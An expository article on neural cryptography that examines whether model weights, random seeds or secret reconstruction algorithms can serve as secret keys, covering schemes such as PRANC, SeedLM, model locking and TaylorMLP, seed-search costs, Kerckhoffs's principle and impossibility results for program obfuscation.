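# Neural Cryptography: Using a Model's Weights or Generator as a Secret Key, and What Security That Can Provide

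## What it means to use a model as a secret key

Neural cryptography is the use of neural networks to encrypt information or to break encryption. The name dates from 2002, when physicists used it for a method that lets two networks agree on a shared key. Later proposals treat a network itself, or the procedure that produces it, as the secret, so that an outsider cannot read a message or use a file.

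A neural network computes its answers by combining an input with a large set of numbers called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights, example by example, until the answers are good enough. Together with the architecture, which is the plan of layers and operations, the weights determine everything the network computes. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who receives them from the developer gets the result of the training without paying to repeat it.

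Suppose a company publishes a file of model weights. The file produces nonsense when opened with ordinary software. The company says that it has scrambled the weights, and that the file is useless to anyone without its private program for reconstructing the working model.

A real company, Nesa, comes fairly close to the invented example. It offers "encrypted" versions of two language models, DistilBERT and a small Llama, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A modified tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbered word fragments) gives the fragments different numbers, and Nesa adapts the model to the new numbering. Nesa aims to hide the customer's text from the server, not the weights from the customer, but its security argument would suit the invented company just as well. Nesa compares its method with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and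 gives a result that only the key holder can read. The comparison lists "standard hardness assumptions" for homomorphic encryption and "massive combinatorial complexity", meaning the number of possible renumberings, for Nesa's own method. Nesa has also opened a public contest to attack the scheme.

### Three proposals

The statement that a network needs a secret can refer to at least three different designs.

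One design uses a network's weights as the key of a cipher. The sender and receiver hold the same network, the sender runs a message through it, and an eavesdropper without the weights should be unable to read the output. The network only has to protect the message and doesn't need to be useful for anything else.

Another design puts a hidden generator between the public file and the weights. A generator is a procedure that produces a model's weights from a shorter description. Nooralinejad, Abbasi and colleagues (2022), in *PRANC*, built one in order to shrink models. It relies on a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers, and always into the same stream from the same seed. PRANC uses the stream to fill $k$ complete networks with random weights $\hat{\theta}_1, \dots, \hat{\theta}_k$. Training leaves those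 networks alone and adjusts only $k$ mixing coefficients, so that the finished weights are

$$\theta = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \hat{\theta}_j$$

Anyone with the seed and the coefficients can rebuild the model. On a standard set of small images, replacing the 269,722 weights of a ResNet-20 network with 10,000 coefficients reduced accuracy from 88.92% to 81.48%. Secrecy is a by-product of the method. The parties share the seed privately and publish the coefficients. Because a slightly different seed yields a completely different set of random networks, Nooralinejad and colleagues call the coefficients "useless to unauthorized parties". The invented company makes nearly the same claim. *SeedLM* (2024) applies similar techniques to large language models, block by block, but only for compression, and it stores the seeds alongside the coefficients.

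Model locking alters a working model so that it is accurate only when the user supplies a key. In *AdvParams* (2021), the owner changes as few as 23 weights, and the key consists of their positions and the changes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, set a small group of influential weights to zero and keep their positions and original values as the key. A lock can also require the user to transform the input with the key. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) describes image classifiers trained on images transformed with a key, so that they perform poorly on untransformed images. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, similarly sort the methods that protect a model's parameters into encryption, other obfuscation, and required transformations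 of the input.

Authors in this field use "encryption" loosely. In the strict sense, encryption turns a file into data that nobody can read or run without first decrypting it with the key. Obfuscation rewrites a program or its weights so that it still works but is hard to understand or invert. The *AdvParams* procedure is called parameter encryption, but the altered file still runs, though badly, and in the case that changes the fewest weights, all but about 0.0002% of them remain readable.

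Some locking schemes store their secret key in hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose memory is meant to stay unreadable even to the machine's owner. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) reorders the weights within each layer of a language model and relies on a TEE to supply the matching order for each layer as the model runs.

### What a key has to be

The usual standard for judging such schemes is Kerckhoffs's principle, which in its modern form says that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The principle comes from military telegraphy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a cipher system. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing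 trouble". The third is that people can communicate and remember the key without written notes, and can easily change it. A company that follows the principle can keep its program private, but it has to design the program as if the enemy had already read it.

Claude Shannon made the same assumption in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which supposes that "the enemy knows the system being used". In response to the objection that real enemies often do not, he argues that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to find the system out. An enemy who does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message can also treat the choice among them as the first part of the key. A hidden method therefore adds some uncertainty, but the amount is limited by the number of plausible methods.

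Shannon also considers a system with a single key, which always performs the same operation. Such a system "has no secrecy", since the enemy can apply the reverse operation. A reconstruction program that takes no key is a system of this kind. The company's file is protected only until an outsider obtains the program or works out what it does.

The requirements for a key follow from these arguments. It has to be secret, because it is the only thing the attacker lacks. It has to be random, because in Shannon's account secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have chosen, and an attacker who can guess the key from the sender's habits or compute it from public material can rule those out. It should be short, because it has to be sent over a channel that nobody can intercept, and each additional secret is one more thing to lose. And the owner must be able to replace it without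 rebuilding the system, because keys leak.

| Candidate | Secret? | Random? | Short? | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | While nobody else can read the machines that hold them | No, the training data shape them | No, thousands to billions of numbers | Usually by training again |
| Seed | Yes, if the file does not contain it | Only if the owner draws it at random from a large range | Yes | Yes, though the owner may have to refit the rest of the model |
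| Algorithm | Until someone leaks it or works it out | No, people write it from known parts | Sometimes | By rewriting the program and reissuing the files |

Trained weights make poor secret keys even before anyone attacks them. At 32 bits each, the weights of ResNet-20, a very small network, take up about 8.6 million bits, while a modern cipher key has 128 or 256. This length also overstates how much an attacker must recover, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weight file but not the function. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the attacker's goal as finding an equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every input, rather than the original weights.

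A seed can meet every requirement, but it is easy to choose one badly. In its experiments, *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* generated the correct keys with an ordinary software random number generator seeded with 42, and used the password "password" for one of the transformations. This does not matter in a test of accuracy, but it would make a product insecure, because 42 is among the first values an attacker would try, even though a 64-bit seed can take about 18 billion billion. *SeedLM* chooses each seed to reproduce a particular block of weights well, so anyone who used its method for secrecy would start with seeds determined by the weights. In PRANC, changing the seed changes the random networks, so the owner has to fit the coefficients again. A new seed also does not protect copies of the old file that are already in circulation, a limit that applies to ordinary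 encryption keys too.

Designers of locked models often use "key" for something that is not a cryptographic key. In *AdvParams*, the key is a list of positions and changes computed from the model, not drawn at random. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "key" is a means of controlling use, not a cryptographic key. They require that it cover few parameters, that the model be unusable without it, and that the model recover with it, but they do not require it to be random.

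*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) begins with a conventional secret, a master key. The owner uses it to derive numerical factors with HMAC-SHA256, a standard function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The published model has altered layers that it cannot correct without these factors. The use of HMAC-SHA256 is a good reason to believe that the factors do not reveal the master key, but it is not evidence that the factors are hard to estimate from the rest of the network. An attacker who can estimate them does not need the master key.

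A secure scheme needs a large number of possible keys, but that alone does not make it secure. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where *b* bits of security means that the best known attack takes about 2 to the power *b* steps. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, roughly 2 to the power 88, so trying them all would take an enormous amount of work. Yet Shannon calculates that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to narrow the solutions down to one, and puzzle solvers find it by hand using letter frequencies. Nesa's renumbering of word fragments looks like the same kind of substitution with a much larger alphabet. *TransLinkGuard* puts the chance of guessing the correct order in a layer at 1 in *d*!, where *d* is the number of values to reorder, but this figure, like the 26! keys, describes only an attacker who guesses blindly.

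### What the attacker holds

A security claim means little without knowing what the attacker has. The weakest attacker has only the downloaded file of scrambled weights and knows nothing about how the company made them.

An attacker with the file and the code also knows the architecture and the reconstruction procedure, and lacks only the key, if there is one. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should assume at least this much. Wang and colleagues do, and they also assume that the attacker has computing power and a limited amount of suitable data for further training. They consider this realistic because most industrial systems use published architectures.

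Another attacker does not have the model file but can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Recovering a model's weights or behaviour this way is called model extraction. Lederer and colleagues treat it as one of two main ways owners lose control of their models. In the other, a customer obtains a copy legally and passes it on in breach of the licence.

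The strongest attacker controls the machine that runs the model. This attacker can stop the program partway, read the memory, and copy the weights once they are decrypted. Encrypting the file on disk does not prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. A TEE is meant to prevent it, but schemes that depend on one inherit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues rely on such hardware to store their keys and explicitly exclude attacks on it from their analysis.

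Where the hypothetical company runs the reconstruction program determines which of these people it must defend against. If it keeps the program on its own servers, outsiders cannot use the published file, so the company had little reason to publish it. If it gives the program to customers, the working weights appear on machines that the customers control.

### What the defender wants to prevent

Defenders also differ in what they count as success. The most modest goal is to stop an attacker from recovering the exact weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines this goal as a game in which the owner trains a model and publishes a disguised version, and the attacker wins by producing weights sufficiently close to the originals. The paper treats a scheme's success in this game as weak evidence of security. Training involves chance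 and the attacker lacks the training data, so the exact weights are hard to reproduce anyway, and many useful attacks don't need them. If the attacker does win, however, that is conclusive evidence that the scheme is insecure.

Their example of failure is TaylorMLP, a scheme for publishing language models in a form that runs up to eight times more slowly than the original. In the layers it disguises, TaylorMLP withholds the weights $W$ and an offset $b$, and publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series (an approximation of a function by successive powers) around a known point $z_0$:

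$$\Theta_n = W \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{n!}$$

Here $\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative of a publicly known function. The scheme is weak because $W$ appears in every coefficient, so dividing one coefficient by another cancels $W$ and leaves an equation whose only unknown is $b$. Solving it gives $b$, and $W$ follows by division. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights in six models, to within 1% of their true values. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of 22 cents. The attackers did not have to guess a key, because TaylorMLP has none.

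A more demanding goal is to prevent the attacker from obtaining a surrogate, a separate model that performs as well as the protected one. The attacker may train it on the protected model's answers, which is called distillation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out when the published file still runs. Their definition of security against efficient use has to limit the attacker to less computation than a single run of the published model, because an attacker with more could distil it. For a company that depends on selling access, a good surrogate does about as much damage as theft of the original.

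The hardest goal is to prevent any use of the model, which is what "useless" implies. A locked image classifier with a hundred categories should do no better than guessing, or about 1% accuracy, even after the attacker trains it further. Under the strictest reading, the file should not even give the attacker a head start over training from nothing. That is hard to achieve when only 23 numbers in the file are wrong and the millions of others keep their trained values. Conventional encryption of the whole file under a random key meets this standard against someone who holds the file and the code, but some machine must decrypt the model before anyone can run it.

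## How much secrecy a hidden seed or a hidden algorithm adds

A company that publishes a model file but wants to control its use can keep secret something much smaller than the weights, such as the seed or the code that turns the seed into weights. The protection depends on how hard the secret is to guess and whether an attacker can get it another way.

### Rebuilding a model from a seed

PRANC builds a model by adding up fixed random networks generated from the seed, each multiplied by a learned coefficient $\alpha_j$. Take a toy model with three weights and two random networks, (0.5, −1.2, 0.3) and (−0.7, 0.4, 1.1). With coefficients 2 and −1, the finished weights are (1.7, −2.8, −0.5). All the learning goes into the two coefficients. Ordinary training works out how much the error $L$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and PRANC converts this into the effect of each coefficient,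 where $\theta_i$ is weight $i$ of the finished model and $\hat{\theta}_{j,i}$ is the same weight in random network $j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\hat{\theta}_{j,i}$$

The recipient can add up the random networks one number at a time, so the process needs little more memory than the finished model. A few weights that rescale signals between layers do not fit the scheme, so the owner sends them separately.

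A small set of coefficients can replace a much larger set of weights, but accuracy drops sharply on harder tasks. Nooralinejad and colleagues replaced the 1.76 million weights of an image classifier with 17,000 coefficients, and its accuracy on ten categories of small images fell from 84.8% to 76.69%. On a hundred categories of larger photographs, replacing 11.2 million weights with 100,000 coefficients reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 61.08%.

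The owner also has to train the model in this form from the start, so a company can't use PRANC to disguise a model it already has. When PRANC fitted 10,000 coefficients as closely as possible to the weights of a finished classifier, accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten categories.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, reduces the recipe further. The seed generates a fixed matrix $W_0$ and a starting point $b_0$, and training adjusts only a short vector $z$, called the latent. Leaving out one negligible term, the weights are

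$$\theta = \tanh(W_0 z + b_0)$$

A latent of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each takes 2,048 bytes. A 4-byte scale factor and a 64-bit seed bring the total to 2,060 bytes. That was enough for 98.60% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 98.99% for the same network with all its 105,866 weights. On a harder task, predicting forest types from map data, a latent four times as long reached 86.64%, compared with 96.13% for the full network. The method does not yet extend to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

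*SeedLM* works on finished language models, but it saves much less space. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B kept about 97.9% of its original accuracy, and its 70 billion weights still take up about 35 gigabytes.

### A language model in 1,024 bytes

A fixed program that takes a seed of $b$ bits can produce at most $2^b$ different models. With a short seed, it can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible weight files, and the chance that a particular trained model is among them is negligible. If a tiny seed appears to reproduce a large model, either the rest of the information comes from somewhere else or the reproduction is poor.

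In the preprint *POKEBALL*, Stephenson (2026) claims to have compressed TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, into a 1,024-byte "seed" stored on a public blockchain. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns the seed's 256 numbers into another 256. The reconstruction procedure repeats the new numbers to fill each of the model's 363 weight tables, with one scale factor and one offset per table.

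The hypernetwork has about 1.3 million learned parameters of its own. At 32 bits each, they take up about 5.2 megabytes, some 5,000 times the size of the seed. The 726 scale factors and offsets alone take more space than the seed. The blockchain record contains none of these numbers, only the seed, a description of the model and some checksums, so a person who has just the record and the published architecture cannot carry out the reconstruction.

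The missing parameters would not restore TinyLlama either. Because there is only one seed, the hypernetwork always produces the same 256 numbers. These and the 726 scale factors and offsets determine every weight, so the whole reconstruction depends on just 982 numbers, or under 4 kilobytes. TinyLlama represents each word fragment by a row of 2,048 weights, which is exactly eight repeats of the 256 numbers. In the usual storage order, every word fragment therefore gets the same row, and the rebuilt model cannot distinguish one word from another.

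Stephenson acknowledges that the reconstruction is lossy and reports no accuracy for it. The procedure ends by checking that the rebuilt file's checksum approximately equals the original's. But closeness between checksums of this type doesn't measure how similar the files are, because files that differ in one bit have unrelated checksums.

In experiments reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed language models about 16-fold with little loss by allowing the recipient to repair the model with further training. At that ratio, TinyLlama would take up more than 100 megabytes.

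A model file can be very small if it builds on something the recipient already has. Dhayalkar used a 4,116-byte add-on to adapt a standard image network to recognise cat and dog breeds, and its accuracy came within about three points of retraining the whole network. Dhayalkar states that the add-on works only on a device that already holds the 94-megabyte original.

### Withholding one part

If a company that uses PRANC withholds the coefficients, outsiders have only random networks and a program for adding them up. They have nothing the model learned, except the few rescaling weights if the company publishes those. They would have to train their own coefficients on their own data. This protects the model well, but only because withholding the coefficients amounts to withholding the model.

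If the seed is kept secret, the coefficients can be public. When Nooralinejad and colleagues rebuilt a classifier with a slightly different seed, its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 9.4%. They conclude that their method, PRANC, can be used for encryption as well as compression.

The experiment shows that a wrong seed fails, even one close to the right one. Any cipher needs this property, but a lock that is easy to guess can have it too. A three-digit padlock set to 418 will not open with 417, yet it has only 1,000 combinations. The experiment does not measure how many seeds an attacker would have to try or how long each attempt would take.

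If the company withholds only the code, the outsider has the seed and the coefficients but has to work out how the code uses them. For PRANC itself this is no obstacle, because the code is public.

### Searching for the seed

If the seed has $b$ bits, each test takes time $t$, and the attacker has $m$ machines, the time to try every seed is

$$T = \frac{2^b \times t}{m}$$

A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. At one millisecond per test, one machine can try them all in about 50 days, and a thousand machines can do it in about 72 minutes. On average, the attacker finds the seed in half that time. Each additional bit in the seed doubles the search time.

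| How the owner chose the seed | Bits | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed default | 0 | One test | One test |
| A number from 0 to 100,000 | 17 | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Clock time in microseconds, known to within 10 seconds | 23 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| A number from 1 to 1 billion | 30 | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| Random, 32 bits | 32 | 50 days | 72 minutes |
| Random, 64 bits | 64 | 585 million years | 585,000 years |
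| Random, 128 bits | 128 | 10²⁸ years | 10²⁵ years |

One millisecond per seed is realistic for at least one kind of search. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) searched for the seeds used by image generators that start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The noise depends on the seed, so they regenerated it for each possible seed and compared it with the finished picture. A simple program tested 100,000 seeds in 85.2 seconds, or 0.85 milliseconds each, and found the right seed for all 1,000 test pictures.

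They then tried to recover the seeds of pictures posted on CivitAI, a site for sharing such images, and succeeded for about 95% of them, taking 140 minutes per seed. If each search covered the full 32-bit range, it tested about half a million seeds per second, roughly 500 times the rate in the table. At that speed, a million machines could try every 64-bit seed in a little over a year, but searching all 128-bit seeds would still be far from feasible.

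Testing a PRANC seed would probably take longer. For the ResNet-20 network with 10,000 coefficients, the attacker has to generate about 2.7 billion random numbers to rebuild one complete candidate. If that takes a second instead of a millisecond, the attack on a 32-bit seed takes 136 years on one machine and 50 days on a thousand. Slowing the test by a factor of a thousand adds only about as much security as making the seed 10 bits longer. This advantage may also disappear, because Dhayalkar describes a more regular kind of random matrix that allows the weights to be rebuilt with almost no computation, which helps the attacker as much as the customer.

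An attacker can easily recognise the right seed, because the correctly rebuilt model works and all the others perform at chance. The attacker could test each model on ten labelled images, one from each of ten categories. A model performing at chance gets five or more right only about once in 600 attempts, so this test eliminates nearly every wrong seed, and a hundred more images eliminate the rest. The sharp fall in accuracy from 74.0% to 9.4% makes the search simpler. The attacker needs only a few examples of the task, not the owner's training data.

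### Seeds that people actually use

The calculation assumes that the owner drew the seed at random from the full range. Machine learning software often does not, because its designers wanted experiments that others could repeat. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the random number generators in common machine learning software. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" unless the user changes it. The version of Keras built into TensorFlow draws a number between 1 and 1 billion. JAX requires users to supply the seed, so security depends on people who may know little about it.

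Several programs take their seed from the system clock. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a tool for training models across many users' devices. The tool seeds its protective noise from the server's time, so a participant who can narrow the starting time to ten seconds has only 10 million values to try.

A seed can also provide less secrecy than its length suggests. PyTorch accepts a 64-bit seed, but Mächtle and colleagues point out that its default CPU generator uses only the lower 32 bits, so two seeds that differ only in the upper 32 bits produce the same numbers. An owner who draws 64 random bits may therefore get only 32 bits of protection, and could not discover the mistake by inspecting the finished model.

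### Predicting the generator

A long random seed is not enough if an attacker can predict the generator's future output from its past output. Most generators in machine learning software only need to look random enough for statistical work, such as shuffling data or setting initial weights. But a cryptographic generator must produce output that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness.

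The generator in *SeedLM*, a linear feedback shift register, illustrates the difference. It keeps the last $K$ bits of its output and computes each new bit from them:

$$x_{n+1} = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} a_i\, x_{n+i-K+1} \mod 2$$

The constants $a_i$ are 0 or 1 and determine which earlier bits are used to compute the next one. When $K$ is 16, anyone who knows the constants and sees 16 consecutive bits can calculate all the bits that follow. If the constants are secret, 32 consecutive bits are generally enough to solve for them. This predictability does no harm in *SeedLM*, which uses the generator only for compression. The Mersenne Twister, PyTorch's default generator on CPUs, is much more complicated, but after 624 consecutive outputs an observer can reconstruct its internal state and predict the rest.

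An attacker must first see some of the generator's output, which PRANC does not publish but other designs might. Suppose a company disguises its weights by adding a pseudorandom stream to them, and the model is an adapted version of a public one with some layers unchanged. An outsider can subtract the public weights of those layers from the published file to recover part of the stream, then compute the rest without guessing the seed.

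The remedy is to use a random seed of at least 128 bits with a cryptographic generator, which few machine learning tools offer. NumPy, for example, takes its default seeds from a secure source but passes them to generators that are not secure. Prabhu and colleagues found only one cryptographic add-on for PyTorch. Its developers had not updated it since 2021, and it needed changes to work with recent versions. Even with a cryptographic generator, all the secrecy comes from the cipher inside it rather than from the neural network.

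### Keeping the algorithm secret

The company might instead publish everything except its program. An outsider who suspects a variant of PRANC can list the likely designs. Suppose, for illustration, that the list covers eight random number generators, eight ways of turning their output into weights, eight orders in which to fill the network, eight scaling rules, sixteen block sizes, sixteen number formats, and four formulas for combining the parts. Together these give about 4.2 million designs, or 22 bits. At one millisecond per test, one machine can try them all in about 70 minutes.

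Designers also don't choose evenly from such a list. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which takes into account the probability $p_i$ of each design:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If there is a 50% chance that the company used the published PRANC code unmodified, and the other 50% is spread evenly over the 4.2 million variants, the entropy falls from 22 bits to 12. Even 12 bits overstates the secrecy, because the attacker's first guess is right half the time.

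A hidden design adds to the secrecy of a hidden seed when the attacker has to guess both at once. In the example, 22 bits for the design and 32 for the seed make 54, and a thousand machines would take about 570 years to try every combination. Making the seed 22 bits longer, which is less than three bytes, would add the same amount of secrecy.

Guessing would fail against an original design, which would not be on the outsider's list, but attackers seldom have to guess. Customers who run the program on their own computers have a copy of its instructions. Standard tools can turn these into a form that a specialist can read, or show what the program does as it runs. The engineers who wrote it remember how it works after they leave. The company's papers, patents and sales material may also describe the method, often to persuade customers that it is sound.

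Leaks can also be partial. If a job advertisement or an error message reveals which generator the company uses, the list in the example shrinks by a factor of eight. A designer might try to prevent this by adding arbitrary constants to the program that nobody could guess. If those constants are random, they are a key, and the company would do better to take them out of the code and protect them as one.

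### Replacing what has leaked

When a key leaks, the owner generates a new one and encrypts the file again. Standard encryption runs at gigabytes per second on an ordinary processor, so encrypting a 35-gigabyte model takes about a minute. If each customer's file has its own key, a leaked key exposes only that customer's file.

When an algorithm leaks, every file that depends on its secrecy is exposed. The company has to invent and test a new method, send a new program to all its customers, and reissue the files. The same engineers will probably design the new method, and their habits may make it easier to guess than the old one.

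Replacing a PRANC seed falls between the two, because the owner must retrain the coefficients. For ResNet-18, the original training took 200 passes through the data on one graphics processor. If the weights themselves are the secret, replacing them means training another model, which for a large language model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

An owner who likes PRANC for its small files can avoid all this by encrypting the coefficients. Ten thousand of them take 40 kilobytes at 32 bits each, and a standard cipher with a random 128-bit key can encrypt them in a fraction of a millisecond. The seed can then be public, and the owner can change the key without retraining.

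### Secret designs as an extra layer

Keeping a cipher's design secret as well as its key can be reasonable. The US National Security Agency has long used classified ciphers, although since 2003 US policy has also permitted AES, a public cipher, for top-secret information. The agency has its own specialists to search for weaknesses and can restrict the equipment to people with security clearance. An opponent who intercepts a message has to discover the method before trying to find the key, and the messages should remain safe even if the method becomes known.

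The legal scholar Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that hiding a defence works best against a first attack, and loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A defender who can change the defence between attacks keeps more of the benefit of secrecy.

By this reasoning, keeping the design secret does little to protect a model file that anyone can download. Attackers can test guesses on their own machines as often as they like without the owner noticing, and the first to succeed can publish the method. Secrecy helps more when the model runs on a company's own servers, because outsiders never have the program, failed attempts may show up in the logs, and the company can change the design without sending anything to customers.

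Secrecy also makes it harder for people who would report a flaw to find it. Outsiders found the weakness in TaylorMLP because they could read the method. Mächtle and colleagues could trace the 32-bit limit to a particular line of PyTorch because its code is public, and they notified the affected projects before publishing. In a private program, the same mistakes could persist for years, and the first outsider to find them might have no reason to tell the owner.

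A company can still gain some time by keeping its program private, because an attacker might need a month, for example, to reverse-engineer it. That month should not count as part of the system's strength, however, because every later attacker can use the first attacker's work.

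## What proofs about obfuscated programs allow and forbid

A company that gives customers its reconstruction program can try to make the program unreadable. Programmers have long done this informally, by renaming variables, adding useless instructions and scrambling the order of steps. These tricks slow a reader down but come with no guarantee. In 2001 a group of cryptographers began to study what an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites programs this way, could ever guarantee. Their results matter for neural networks too, because a network is a program whose code includes its weights.

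### The virtual black box

An obfuscator meets the strictest standard if an attacker who can study the obfuscated program in any way learns nothing that they could not also learn by sending inputs to the original and reading the answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) call such an obfuscated program a virtual black box in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of the 2001 paper.

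In the formal definition, the obfuscator $O$ turns a program $P$ into a program $O(P)$ that computes the same function and is not drastically larger or slower. For every efficient attacker $A$ there also has to be an efficient simulator $S$, which can query $P$ but never sees its code, such that

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|}) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon(|P|)$$

The notation $S^{P}(1^{|P|})$ means that the simulator is given the size of $P$ and can run $P$ on inputs of its choice. The gap $\varepsilon$ must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the program's size as that size grows.

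The attacker only has to answer a yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether it contains a certain constant. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because they set out to prove that no general obfuscator can meet it. If the attacker could produce outputs of any length, the requirement would fail trivially, because the attacker could output the obfuscated program itself, and the simulator could not do the same for a function too complicated to reconstruct from queries.

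### A pair of programs that gives away a secret

The impossibility proof starts with two random secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each $k$ bits long. One program, $C$, is a password check that pays out $\beta$ for the right password and a string of zeros for anything else:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0^k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its partner, $D$, takes another program as input, runs it on $\alpha$ and checks the result:

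$$D(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attacker who has obfuscated versions of $C$ and $D$ can feed the code of $C$ to $D$ without understanding either program. Obfuscation does not change what either program computes, so $D$ runs $C$ on $\alpha$, obtains $\beta$ and returns 1.

Suppose the pair instead contains, in place of $C$, a program $Z$ that returns zeros for every input. When the attacker feeds $Z$ to $D$, $D$ returns 0 unless $\beta$ is all zeros, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The attacker can therefore tell almost with certainty whether the pair contains $C$ or $Z$ by running one program on the other.

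The simulator cannot reliably answer this yes-or-no question. Querying $C$ returns zeros unless the query happens to be $\alpha$. Querying $D$ returns 0 unless the submitted program happens to return $\beta$ on $\alpha$, and the simulator has no code for $C$ to submit. With 128-bit secrets, even a trillion queries would succeed with a probability of only about 3 in 10²⁷. The attacker can answer the question, which contradicts the definition.

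The argument so far uses two programs, but the definition concerns only one. Barak and colleagues therefore combine them into a single program with an extra input bit. The combined program behaves like $C$ when the bit is 0 and like $D$ when it is 1. The attacker makes two copies, fixes the bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and gives the first copy to the second as input.

The proof needs another step for circuits, which are programs built from logic gates, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and the obfuscated $C$ may be too long to fit into $D$. Barak and colleagues therefore give $D$ a secret encryption key and three functions. The first returns encrypted copies of the bits of $\alpha$. The second takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation, such as AND, and returns the encrypted result. The third returns $\alpha$ if it receives encrypted bits that decrypt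 to $\beta$.

The attacker uses $D$ to evaluate the obfuscated $C$ gate by gate on encrypted bits. This produces an encrypted $\beta$, which the attacker submits to receive $\alpha$. Someone who can only query $C$ cannot do this because they don't have access to its gates.

If the programs also include a component that returns the description of $D$ to anyone who enters $\alpha$, an attacker can reconstruct the complete original source code from any working version, however thoroughly it has been scrambled.

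The circuit construction uses encryption and therefore needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Barak and colleagues show that any efficient obfuscator could be used to build one-way functions. So if an efficient obfuscator existed, the construction would work and defeat it. The proof that efficient obfuscators are impossible therefore does not depend on any unproved assumption.

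### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out any method that turns every program into a virtual black box. Barak and colleagues extend it to obfuscators with unlimited computing time, and to obfuscators whose output programs may occasionally give wrong answers. They also construct encryption schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that encrypts with it. A company therefore cannot argue that an obfuscated program containing a key is safe merely because the cipher is secure.

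The result also applies to very simple circuits, namely threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, if standard assumptions hold, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A threshold gate adds up its inputs and returns 1 when the total passes a limit, as a simple artificial neuron does. Some neural networks with few layers therefore cannot be turned into virtual black boxes.

Those networks are artificial, though. Barak and colleagues describe their example as somewhat contrived, and an ordinary image classifier has no component that takes the classifier's code as input and tests it for a secret. The proof does not rule out a method that works for a particular useful family of programs. Anyone who claims to have such a method for neural networks has to prove that it works for them, and cannot rely on a general tool.

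### Hiding how a program works

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, usually shortened to iO. It concerns two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size that give the same answer for every input. After obfuscation, no efficient attacker should be able to tell which of them the owner started with:

$$C_0(x) = C_1(x) \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad O(C_0) \approx_c O(C_1)$$

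The symbol $\approx_c$ means that any efficient test gives nearly the same results on both sides. For example, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would become indistinguishable after obfuscation.

A very slow form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) lists all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and publishes the first one that computes the required function. Two circuits of the same size that compute the same function lead to the same published file, so nobody can tell from the file which one the owner had. The search takes far too long to carry out, but it shows that iO removes every detail of the program that its function does not determine.

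It is harder to say what iO hides in a single program. In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum defined best-possible obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of about the same size that computes the same function. They proved that this definition is equivalent to iO for efficient obfuscators.

Barak and colleagues already give the main step. Suppose that another tool $O'$ hides the program $P$ particularly well. The owner pads $P$ with idle instructions until it is as long as $O'(P)$, then applies iO and publishes the result. The padded $P$ and $O'(P)$ have the same length and function, so applying iO to either gives indistinguishable results. Anyone who holds $O'(P)$ can therefore apply iO to it and obtain a file indistinguishable from the published one, which means the published file cannot reveal anything that $O'(P)$ hides.

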